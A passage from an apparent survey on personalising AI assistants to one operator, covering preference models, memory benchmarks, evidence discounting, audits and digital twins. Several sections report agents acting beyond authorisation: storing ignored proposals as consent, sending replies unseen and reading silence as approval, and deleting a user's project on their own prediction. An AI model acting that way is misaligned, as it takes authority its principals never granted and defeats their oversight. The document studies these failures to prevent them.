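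A different approach is to model how the person decides, in the hope that the same habits show up in other tasks. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe a choice in two stages. The person first simplifies each feature, for example by treating any number of children above zero as the same. They then combine the simplified features to compare the options. With a Bradley–Terry rule for the second stage, this gives

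$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \big[h_j(a_j) - h_j(b_j)\big]\Big)$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the values of feature $j$ for the two options, and $h_j$ is the person's way of simplifying it. In an extended version, $h_j$ can depend on another feature. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every $h_j$ is a straight line.

The shape of $h_j$ can greatly affect predictions outside the range of past choices. Suppose every plumber Ruth has considered could come either the same day or in a week. When prices are equal, she picks the same-day plumber 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3 points. Two shapes fit these choices equally well: a straight line, which spreads the 3 points evenly over seven days, and a step, which gives all 3 points to same-day service. If Ruth now chooses between a plumber who can come in one week and another who can come in two, the line gives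 another gap of 3 points and predicts that she will pick the earlier one with 95% probability. But if she cares only about same-day service, she is indifferent between them, and the true probability is 50%.

Cousins and colleagues fitted their model separately to each of 55 participants in the kidney studies described earlier. It averaged 90% accuracy in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression. Its main benefit was describing how people decided. For one participant, it found two patterns that logistic regression did not. The participant cared far more about the difference between no dependents and one than about the difference between one and two, and considered the years of life a transplant would add only when the patient had no dependents.

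The test used held-out choices from the same kidney task, so it is still unknown whether such rules transfer to new kinds of decisions. Even a flexible $h_j$ fitted to Ruth's choices between same-day and one-week plumbers can't show what she thinks about a two-week wait. She could settle that herself if the assistant showed her the rule in words. She may also not want the assistant to copy some of her shortcuts, such as picking short drafts when rushed. The paper suggests identifying such shortcuts in the fitted model and replacing them with a rule the person chooses.

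### Situations where a preference should not apply

An assistant that predicts well across subjects and tasks can still fail on the tribunal problem, in which it knows Ruth's preference and should set it aside. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair share a stored preference and a request, and differ only in the circumstances. For example, someone who likes extremely spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In one situation they have their own bowl, and in the other they are sharing it with a person who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

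Each model completed every pair in two formats, choosing among four prepared replies in one and writing its own reply in the other. A model succeeded only if it applied the preference where it fit, ignored it where it didn't, and answered the request in both cases. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations (%) | Wrote suitable answers in both (%) | Used the preference in both written answers (%) |
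|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Models were much better at choosing a suitable reply than at writing one. When a model chose correctly both times on a pair, it still used the preference in both of its own written answers 72% to 92% of the time. Cutting the stored preferences from 16 to 5 made little difference to the choices. A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true but not apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%. But in the multiple-choice version, it made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference where it did fit.

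The size of the problem is uncertain because another language model scored the written answers, and nobody compared its scores with human judgments. In one pair, a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told them to skip the urn and walk to a better café later. The scorer counted this as a failure, but a coffee lover might well have been pleased with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as suggesting one dish for eating alone and another for sharing, although such answers can be sensible when the circumstances are unclear.

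The researchers rewrote flawed situations in 107 of a sample of 200 pairs before two annotators checked the sample. Both annotators chose the intended answer for 180 pairs and the opposite answer for 16. The models had been tested on the original versions. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, though they probably can't explain why most models did well at choosing and all of them did badly at writing.

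An email assistant could use that difference. For the tribunal, it could write one draft that follows Ruth's preference for brevity and another that ignores it, then choose between them. Lu and colleagues propose testing a procedure like this but haven't yet done so.

### Decisions that nobody can check

All these methods were developed on decisions with known answers. Meta-learning in particular needs query sets made up of choices people have already made. Such answers are easiest to collect when people can judge the options quickly, as with two short drafts or two clips of a robot. Suppose Ruth now wants the assistant to choose between two 20-page maintenance contracts. She can't tell which is better for her without a lawyer, and a bad clause might not matter for years. The main objection to relying on a preference meta-learner is that it may do well on the decisions used to train and test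 it but fail on those nobody can check.

One model might predict what Ruth would choose if she fully understood the options, and another what appeals to her at first glance. Their predictions almost always match for short emails, so training on those emails doesn't favour either model. They differ on the contracts, where the more readable one might be the one she can't cancel. Using simulated agents, Shah and colleagues showed that a model can predict choices accurately and still be far from identifying what someone wants.

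Meta-learning can make this worse because the model also learns how to interpret a new person's answers. If the people in training were patient, consistent and judging simple things, the model will interpret Ruth's answers as if the same were true of her. As with Priya, more answers won't necessarily correct the mistake.

The objection doesn't establish that the model will fail. Ruth's dislike of risk may show in small choices and matter just as much in large ones. A reward model trained only on her own comparisons would face the same problem with far less data. Researchers could partly test whether the model's predictions hold up in harder decisions by using ones that are expensive but possible to check. They could have 20 managers go through contracts with a lawyer, keep those choices out of training, and see how well the model predicts them. Poor predictions would be a clear warning, though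 good ones would be only indirect evidence about decisions that even managers with lawyers find too difficult. None of the studies above includes a test like this.

### Noticing novelty and asking

As a safeguard, the assistant can ask Ruth when it notices that a decision is unfamiliar, provided the answer is worth the interruption. This can work well when the input shows that the decision is new. In a Gaussian-process model, for example, a choice between plumbers has little similarity to any choice between emails, so the forecast stays near 50% and the assistant has good reason to ask.

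New situations are harder to notice because everything in them can look familiar. Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge whether a stored preference was relevant to each situation in a pair, and it marked the preference as relevant to both in 98.6% of pairs. It did much better at judging whether the preference should be applied, approving 87.9% of the uses that fitted and 25.2% of those that didn't.

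At those rates, the assistant could still ask many unnecessary questions. Suppose 50 of Ruth's next 1,000 messages call for setting a preference aside. The assistant would catch 37 of them and miss 13. It would also raise 115 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its questions would be about a real exception.

CLIPR instead may ask the person only after its accuracy on a batch of decisions falls well below its past average. If that average is 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the setting used in most of the experiments puts the threshold at 65%, so at least four decisions in a batch of ten must be wrong before it reacts. CLIPR also needs the person to accept or correct every decision. Ruth might do that for emails, but she couldn't for the contracts.

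Asking her to pick a contract wouldn't help much either. She would be guessing, and her guess would enter the record like any other comparison. The assistant could instead ask about something she can judge, such as whether she would pay 10% more to be able to cancel at a month's notice, and leave the clauses to her lawyer. But it can ask this only if it recognises that cancellation terms matter. Otherwise it will treat the contracts as routine and choose one without asking.

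## Remembering preferences across sessions and noticing when they change

Ruth's assistant may need something it learned from her months earlier, and it then depends on what it stored. If it kept too little, it will ask her again, and if it kept the wrong things, it may act on a preference she has dropped or never had.

### What to store

A useful record contains the evidence, the context it applies to, its date, and whether the operator said it or the system inferred it. After a month, part of Ruth's record might look like this:

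| Entry | Context | Date | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the short draft over the long one | Repairs, calm tenant | 3 March | Ruth's choice |
| "Never promise a date for a repair" | All tenants | 10 March | Ruth's words |
| Prefers short replies | Repairs | 17 March | Inferred from 12 choices |
| Repair replies can go out without her seeing them | Repairs | 24 March | Assistant's suggestion, which she didn't answer |

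A conclusion can stay in an assistant's memory after the evidence for it is discarded. If Ruth says she was rushed when she made those 12 choices, the assistant must delete them and also reconsider what it inferred from them. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of skipping the second step. When the researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left the old conclusion in place, accuracy on later questions fell from 99.6% to 90.7%, because the agent kept retrieving the conclusion. Linking each conclusion to its evidence lets the system find the ones it needs to redo.

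But evidence alone is hard to act on. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of someone who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Memory systems that store pieces of the history give the agent some past purchases and a negative review, and the agent orders the wrong wine or none. With a stored conclusion such as "doesn't want Penfolds", the agent would have known which brand to avoid. An assistant therefore needs conclusions to act on and the evidence to revise them.

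Recording the date of each rule helps when nobody remembers making it. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and the tool filtered it out for months. The only sign of a problem was that colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found first. If the rule had been dated, the tool could have asked after six months whether it still applied.

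### Comparisons, weights or notes

The assistant can store an operator's preferences as comparisons, adapted weights or written notes. Comparisons are the safest option. Five hundred pairs of short emails take up less than a megabyte, and if the company replaces its reward model, the new model can be fitted to the same choices.

Adapted weights are smaller, but they are useless without their base functions, and it is hard to remove one answer's effect from them. In the earlier gradient example, Omar's first pick of a thorough draft moved each weight by 0.60, and a second identical pick would have moved it by a further 0.31. If he withdraws the first pick, subtracting 0.60 leaves a change of 0.31, but the correct change is 0.60, which is the result of fitting the second pick alone from the shared start. The size of each step depends on the steps before it, so the assistant has to refit from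 the remaining comparisons, and it can do that only if it kept them.

Notes can hold a rule like "never promise a date", which would take many comparisons to express, but whoever writes the note decides what to leave out. A sensible design keeps the comparisons and Ruth's own words as the permanent record, and recomputes weights and summaries from it.

### Remembering how someone wants to be helped

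In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether current memory systems can learn preferences from months of ordinary use. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers preferences about how an assistant should help, such as how much to explain and when to act without asking.

It has four simulated people, based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the US version of *The Office*. The researchers changed names, workplaces and places so that a language model couldn't rely on knowing the shows. Each person has 14 preferences, each with one setting for work and one for personal life. The two settings differ for 18 of the 56 preferences.

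Each person goes through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant carries out a task with working tools, and the person reacts to how it behaves without naming the preferred setting. In the other five, a consequence of something the assistant did leads the person to change one setting. At the end, the researchers test each of the 28 settings three times in short, separate sessions. During these tests, the assistant sees only what its memory system supplies, not the earlier conversations.

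Of the four memory systems, file memory has a language model condense old conversations into one text file, which the assistant reads in full. Simple RAG stores the raw messages and retrieves those most similar to the person's current message. Mem0 and MemOS, two existing memory products, first process conversations into memories, then search those memories using the current message. The researchers combined each system with four language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages over the four models.

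| Memory | Correct setting (%) | Correct in both contexts, where they differ (%) | Correct both before and after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Simple RAG | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File memory | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

After four months of sessions, the three retrieval systems did no better than having no memory and barely better than random choice, which would get 45.2% of the settings right. File memory gained 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 15.6. That average is fragile because it covers only four people and about half of it comes from one of them, for whom file memory gained nearly 20 points. Two others gained less than 5 points each.

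Retrieval failed because the systems used a standard setup that searches with the person's latest message. A message about moving an appointment resembles earlier messages about appointments, not the complaint that the assistant explains too much. In a sample of the tests that Li and colleagues checked, a preference that applied reached the assistant in 7 of 334 cases with the retrieval systems and in 60 of 111 with file memory. One person had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four systems had stored the objection, but only file memory showed it to the assistant when the next such decision came up. A system that also searched for "how does this person feel about reminders?" might do much better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

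File memory had the opposite problem and applied preferences too widely. Where work and personal settings differed, an assistant with file memory got both right less often than one with no memory, and in 26.9% of these cases it carried one context's setting into the other. In a personal session, one person had asked to deal with one task at a time, and the file recorded this as a general rule. In a work test where the person wanted several topics organised together, three of the four language models then chose one at a time in every run. The context column in Ruth's record is meant to prevent this, although *PairPref*'s results suggest that models would sometimes ignore it.

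The models also didn't always follow a preference they knew. When the researchers supplied the correct setting, the models nearly always selected it, but they often failed to carry out five of the settings. A separate language model judged that replies followed these five in only 60% of the cases where the assistant had selected them, compared with 95% for the other settings. Most of the five required the assistant to say less. In one case, the assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

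These results support keeping a short profile that the assistant always reads, at least for preferences that apply to nearly every message. *Leto* (2026), a memory system with such a profile, gave the agent the relevant preference in 84% of cases on a test of preference-following, compared with 12% to 69% for other memory systems. When the agent had the preference, it followed it 64% of the time, more often than with the other systems. No memory system can fix the remaining 36%, because the agent already had the preference in those cases.

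### Suggestions that turn into preferences

The entry in Ruth's record about sending repair replies without Ruth seeing them first began as the assistant's idea. She was busy and moved on to something else. A memory system that stores only the content of the entry would save it as a fact about her.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens. In its main example, an assistant offers to decline cold sales pitches from now on without asking first. The user agrees in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The benchmark has 160 scenarios of this kind, placed in histories of 18 sessions, and a model gets credit only if it acts correctly in both versions.

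No combination of memory system and language model got more than 23% of the pairs right. Models given the full conversations still scored only 3% to 14%, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. Stating whether the user had accepted a proposal helped more. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek scored 7% when it received only the proposals and 73% when it also received their status.

When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored proposal.

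The error can then reinforce itself. The assistant sends Ruth's repair replies without showing her, so she never objects, and it counts her silence as approval. Suppose it assumes that she would stay silent 90% of the time if she approved of this and 50% of the time if she didn't. Each silence then multiplies the odds that she approves by 1.8. Starting from even odds, five silences raise the probability to 95%, and the assistant has less and less reason to ask her, which would correct the error. But she would have been silent whatever she thought, because she never saw the replies, so the five silences are no evidence that she approves.

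This loop is only an argument, since Chen and colleagues leave measuring how such errors build up to future work. But the conditions for it are common. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they found that users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if the matter were settled. Agents treated the proposals users hadn't taken up the same way as those they had implicitly accepted.

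The proposed remedy is a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and the supporting dialogue. The agent must check the ledger before taking any action with real consequences. With LangMem, another memory system, the ledger cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The share of pairs with both actions right rose only to 36% for DeepSeek and 51% for Qwen, partly because asking about something the user has already agreed to also counts as a failure. For an email assistant, asking too often is a real problem, but a much smaller one than sending letters nobody authorised.

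A preference meta-learner should likewise train on comparisons in which Ruth saw both drafts, and never count a draft it sent on its own as a choice she made.

### Discounting old evidence

An agent can do worse with outdated memories than with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

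The simplest defence is to let evidence fade. Suppose the assistant keeps two counts for Ruth's repair emails, $b$ for the brief drafts she picked and $t$ for the thorough ones. At each new message it multiplies both by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and if it asks her to choose, it adds 1 to the count for the draft she picks. Its forecast that she will pick the brief draft is

$$\frac{b + 1}{b + t + 2}$$

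The added 1 and 2 act as a prior of even odds, and the forecast returns to that prior as the counts fade. In a preference meta-learner, the forecast would instead return to the one for a typical operator, which is a better default than even odds.

If Ruth always picks the brief draft, the probability of an error under this forecast is $1/(b+2)$. If a wrong draft is as bad as ten questions, the assistant following the earlier rule asks whenever $b$ is below 8. Without discounting, it asks eight times and then stops, but with discounting, $b$ keeps falling below 8 and the assistant has to keep asking to raise it.

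| Weight kept per message ($\gamma$) | Messages until an answer loses half its weight | Questions once her preference is clear | Most wrong drafts sent before the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | Never | None | No limit |
| 0.99 | 69 | About 1 message in 12 | 11 |
| 0.97 | 23 | About 1 in 4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | About 2 in 5 | 2 |

The last column applies if Ruth starts to prefer thorough drafts without telling the assistant or correcting what it sends. Her first surprising answer lowers the assistant's confidence enough that it asks about every message for a while. Choosing the thorough draft seven or eight times is then enough to reverse its forecast.

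Faster forgetting therefore means a lot more questions. At 0.95, Ruth answers about 40 questions per 100 messages to confirm something that may not have changed for a year, and she gets only up to nine fewer wrong drafts than at 0.99 each time she does change. If she changes her mind once a year, 0.99 is clearly better. A single rate is also crude, because her dislike of vague promises may last for decades, while her interest in a particular plumber may end the next time he is late. A company with records from many operators could use meta-learning to learn a separate rate for each kind of preference, though this isn't done in any of the studies here.

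Discounting also doesn't distinguish a real change in preference from the inconsistent answers people often give when nothing has changed. Waiting for more evidence avoids overreacting but delays the response to a real change. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes this difficulty in its own memory system. Just after a real change, a search retrieves old facts along with new ones that contradict them, which raises the system's uncertainty and may delay the correction when it is most needed.

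When Ruth tells the assistant that a preference has changed, it doesn't need to wait for her old answers to count for less. *TransMem* (2026) describes a system that stores each update as a transition from one preference to another. It had the best overall scores of the systems compared on two tests of personal memory, using two Qwen language models. Storing the transition keeps the old preference on record, so the assistant can still answer questions about the past, such as why last year's replies were so short.

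### Changes that nobody states

Operators often mention an event and leave the assistant to infer how it affects their preferences. *EvoMemState* (2026) gives the example of a user who used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer beach trips and is now recovering from a knee injury. When the user asks for holiday ideas, a system may retrieve only the hiking memory because it resembles the request, and recommend a mountain trip. Even with all three memories available, an agent may give too much weight to the old preference for hiking.

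*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in detail. One of its simulated users likes to discuss ideas through Socratic questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks, but she never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five answers, one of which is in the Socratic style she used to prefer.

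The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept only questions that a panel of five models, some also among the 25, got wrong without seeing the conversations. This removes questions that can be answered with common sense.

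Models did only slightly worse on this benchmark when a preference had changed, though people often cite it as proof that models can't keep up with change. Averaged over the 25 models, accuracy was 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Both effects appear in all 25 models, so they are real, but most of the errors come from a general difficulty in using a long history. When the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the accuracy gap grew to 5.7 points and the outdated answer made up 47.7% of errors.

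The more revealing experiment used two newer models and 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Gemini 4 Argon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

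Removing everything irrelevant didn't help, so the models were failing to infer the changed preference from the event, not simply losing the event in a long text. Writing notes made the results worse, even though the instructions asked for changed preferences, which is a good reason to keep the conversations after summarising them. Search didn't help either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than picking conversation turns at random would have, because a conversation about a promotion, for example, doesn't mention how the person likes to discuss philosophy.

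People don't always reach the benchmark's conclusions either. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer on 86.7% of 60 questions. That is far above the models' scores, but the annotators had an easier task.

Real events are even less predictable. For the same project, 160 people described events they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, from 1 to 7, six of their preferences that each event might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. Li, Paranjape and colleagues counted a change if at least two of the six ratings, but not all six, shifted by three points or more. That happened after 17.5% of 470 events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Some ratings would have moved that far without any event,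 so the true effect is probably smaller.

An assistant that revised its estimate of Ruth's preferences after every event would therefore usually be wrong. Suppose she mentions that her firm has taken on 200 more flats. She may want shorter replies because she has less time, or longer ones because she doesn't know the new tenants, but most likely she wants what she wanted before. The assistant should treat the event as a reason to ask. It could show her two drafts of the next message to a new tenant, or temporarily discount her older answers on the preferences that the event might affect. This limits the extra questions to the times when a change is most likely, which a constant discount can't do.

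### Whether corrections fall over time

If the memory works, Ruth should have to correct the assistant less each month. Her edits are a natural measure of this because they take her time and she makes them anyway. They are also good evidence of her taste. When she deletes an opening pleasantry and sends the rest, the two versions differ in only one respect, so comparing them shows exactly what she objected to. The assistant has to separate such edits from factual corrections, such as changing the day the plumber is coming, which aren't evidence of her style.

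CIPHER, from the kitchen comparison above, is an early system of this kind, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2024. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edit and stores it with the context. For a new document, the system combines the descriptions from the most similar contexts. Over a long series of summaries and emails, a simulated user had to edit less in total with CIPHER than with methods that reused the raw edits or learned a single preference for all contexts.

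A drop in corrections from real people is easy to misread. Illingworth made no corrections for months while the research tool was hiding useful papers. Ruth might also edit less because she is tired of editing, or because the messages are simpler now that winter's boiler problems are over.

A company can measure how much of a fall in edits comes from the assistant's learning by keeping a copy of its memory from the first week and using it to write a few randomly chosen drafts later. Suppose Ruth edited 40% of drafts in week one and edits 10% in week ten. If in week ten she edits 30% of the drafts written from the old memory, then what the assistant has learned since week one accounts for 20 percentage points of the fall, and the other 10 would have happened anyway. Ruth has to make a few extra edits for the test. It can't detect preferences she has given up expressing altogether, so the assistant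 would have to ask her about those.

The average also doesn't show how well a system recovers after a change. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) ranked memory methods by long-run accuracy and then by how well they recovered after a shift. For simple text-matching methods on one dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.30 when the shift was an interruption, so methods with higher long-run accuracy tended to recover worse. A company that chose its memory system by average edits per month could easily pick one that serves Ruth well until her preferences change and then adapts poorly.

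*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out rules for the simulated people used to test recovery. About a tenth of them never change their preferences, which catches systems that detect changes that didn't happen. The others vary in how openly they signal a change, from not at all to plainly. After each change, the preference has to matter in at least three later sessions, or the assistant would have no chance to get it wrong.

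## Testing whether the model is faithful to the operator

Ruth can only correct what she notices, so even a real fall in her edits doesn't show that the assistant represents her well. Evaluators also need to decide whether representing her well means predicting her next choice, predicting her judgement after she has thought about it, or acting in ways she would endorse.

### Three standards that can conflict

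Suppose a tenant sends Ruth an insulting email at eleven at night. If she saw two draft replies then, she would pick the sharp one, though by morning she would prefer the polite one. An assistant that predicts her next choice would send the sharp reply, and one that predicts her considered judgement would send the polite one. But Ruth wants to decide for herself how to answer an insult, so she would endorse only an assistant that waits until morning.

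*Guardian Angels* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes AI models that each emulate a single person. Replies to it on the forum LessWrong give harder cases. In one, an agent deletes a project from someone's computer because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that they will never finish it. They could agree with the prediction and still be furious. Another reply asks whether a model of someone addicted to sports betting should find her better odds or help her stop. Her next choice probably conflicts with her considered judgement, and neither settles how far an assistant may go in stopping her.

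Held-out comparisons test only whether the model predicts Ruth's next choice. To measure her considered judgement, the assistant can show her the same pair again on a quiet day, along with what happened after the reply went out. To measure endorsement, it has to ask her whether she was happy for it to act without her. It can't infer this from her past choices, because they reflect her mistakes as well as what she wants, and none of them was about the assistant's authority.

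For most emails about boilers, all three standards lead to the same result, so quick tests of the next choice are good enough. The slower questions are worth Ruth's time when a message involves anger, money or something hard to undo.

### Reading the scores

Suppose the assistant predicts 76% of Ruth's held-out choices. A model of the average person predicts 70%, and her retest ceiling, the limit set by how often she repeats her own answers, is 85%. The assistant has covered 6 of the 15 points between the average-person model and the ceiling, or 40%. This is a better measure of how well it represents Ruth in particular than dividing its score by the ceiling, which gives 89% for the assistant but also 82% for the average-person model.

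Calibration needs a separate check because the assistant uses its stated probabilities to decide when to ask. Suppose it predicts that every manager has an 80% chance of picking the brief draft, but half of them pick it 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The forecast is calibrated across the whole group, but it is wrong for each manager. If an error is as bad as asking four questions, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. It estimates that chance at 20% for everyone, so it never asks the second half, who would get the wrong draft 35% of the time. A company should check calibration separately for each operator, or at least for groups with similar tastes.

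The model's faithfulness to the operator is difficult to test from a record of ordinary use. The assistant asks the operator when it is unsure and acts without asking when it is confident, so the record contains plenty of answers for its 60% forecasts and almost none for its 95% forecasts.

If reversing the labels on Ruth's past choices (the flip-rate test) or replacing her record with Omar's barely changes the drafts, the assistant isn't tailoring them to her.

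Averages can also hide failures with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and fill in a personality questionnaire as each user would. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But because GPT-4 gave nearly everyone a high score, its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

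Two of the smaller models had an average error of only 0.47 on openness without seeing any posts. The random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, since always guessing the average of a bell-shaped distribution gives an error about 30% smaller than drawing from it at random. All four models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but both checks are worth copying. A developer can run the model without any personal data, and can split the results by how unusual people are, as long as they use separate answers to identify who is unusual.

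### An audit of decisions made alone

The assistant has to ask Ruth about some of the decisions it makes without her in order to test them. Suppose it has answered 1,000 messages on its own. It picks 50 at random and, for each one, shows her the draft it sent and the best alternative, in random order and without saying which it sent. She picks the alternative in five cases.

The estimated disagreement rate is 5/50, or 10%. Its 95% margin of error is approximately

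$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{50}} = 0.083$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. A method that works better for small counts gives a range of 4% to 21%, so somewhere between 40 and 210 of the 1,000 replies may have been ones she wouldn't have picked. Halving the margin would take 200 checks. Even if she had agreed every time, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

Some of the five disagreements may be slips by Ruth. The assistant can ask her again a few days later, but it should also repeat some of the 45 agreements, because repeating only the disagreements can only lower the number of disagreements.

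The audit can also show whether personalisation helped. Suppose the average-person model would have disagreed with Ruth on nine of the same 50 messages, compared with the assistant's five. The two models chose the same draft for 42 of the messages, so only the other eight are useful for comparing them. The assistant agreed with Ruth on six of those and the average-person model on two. If the models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the assistant would happen about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that personalisation helped. Drawing extra checks from messages on which the models disagree would be more efficient, but those checks should be kept separate from the estimate of the overall rate.

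The company can check the assistant's confidence in the same way. If the assistant was 95% confident on average, there should have been about 2.5 disagreements, but there were five. Five or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If a second audit gave the same result, for a total of ten in 100, that probability would be 3%, and the company should start to treat the assistant as overconfident.

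A random sample mostly contains routine messages. If one message in a hundred is serious, such as an eviction notice, there is a 61% chance that 50 random checks will include no serious messages. The assistant should check serious messages at a higher rate, or not send them on its own.

### Evidence from digital twins

The most thorough tests of language models against real individuals use digital twins, which are models that answer questions as a particular person would, usually after reading that person's earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic choices. They then invited these people to take part in 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions.

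Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduced differences between people.

| What the predictions were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
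| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers made the twins barely more accurate than demographics alone did, but it improved the correlation, so the twins got better at predicting who would give higher answers than whom. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people would answer 2 and 4. A model that uses only demographics predicts 3 for both, and their full twins predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. Similarly, an email assistant might learn that Ruth wants shorter replies than Omar but still send both of them replies that are too long.

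The twins also varied less than the people they represented, on 154 of 164 measures. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Two earlier studies had reported twins that were 85% and 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. On scales like these, such ratios make a model look better than it is. In the new studies, even random answers were 84% as accurate as the twins. The main twins used GPT-4.1, which received the answers as input but had not been trained to learn from them. Newer models and a version fine-tuned on the earlier answers did no better overall. But nobody tried a preference meta-learner, so the results don't rule out better methods.

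HugAgent, a study by MIT researchers and others, found more encouraging results for using personal information. The researchers interviewed 54 people and had language models predict their opinions on topics such as healthcare and surveillance. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, the interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model reached 68.6%, while people matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time two weeks later. Longer interviews didn't reliably help, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more of the conversation. On healthcare, when someone changed their mind, GPT-4o usually predicted the direction of the change correctly, but it correctly predicted whether people would change their minds only 49.4% of the time.

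Simple baselines remain hard to beat. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the average of other people's answers to a question predicted an individual's answer better than a language model given a description of that person. The average did better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, and one of the language models it beat had been trained on 170 earlier studies. An assistant can't use this baseline directly, because nobody else has answered the same email. But a model trained on everyone's choices is a close substitute, and a personal model that predicts an operator's choices no better than that substitute hasn't been shown to represent that operator in particular.

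### Individual agreement and population fit

Choosing prompts by how well they predict individual operators won't necessarily improve a company's picture of all its operators. Suppose six of ten managers prefer brief drafts and four prefer thorough ones. A model that predicts "brief" for everyone is right about six managers, but it puts the share who prefer brief drafts at 100% instead of 60%. Another model could predict "brief" for six managers and "thorough" for four, which matches the true shares, and still be wrong about six of the ten.

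In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (November 2026) had three language models predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, using six facts about each person. A formal, survey-style prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on one question, about confidence in federal oversight, but moved its predicted mix of answers further from the real one. The agreement score rose because the predictions were more spread out, even though the average error had not shrunk.

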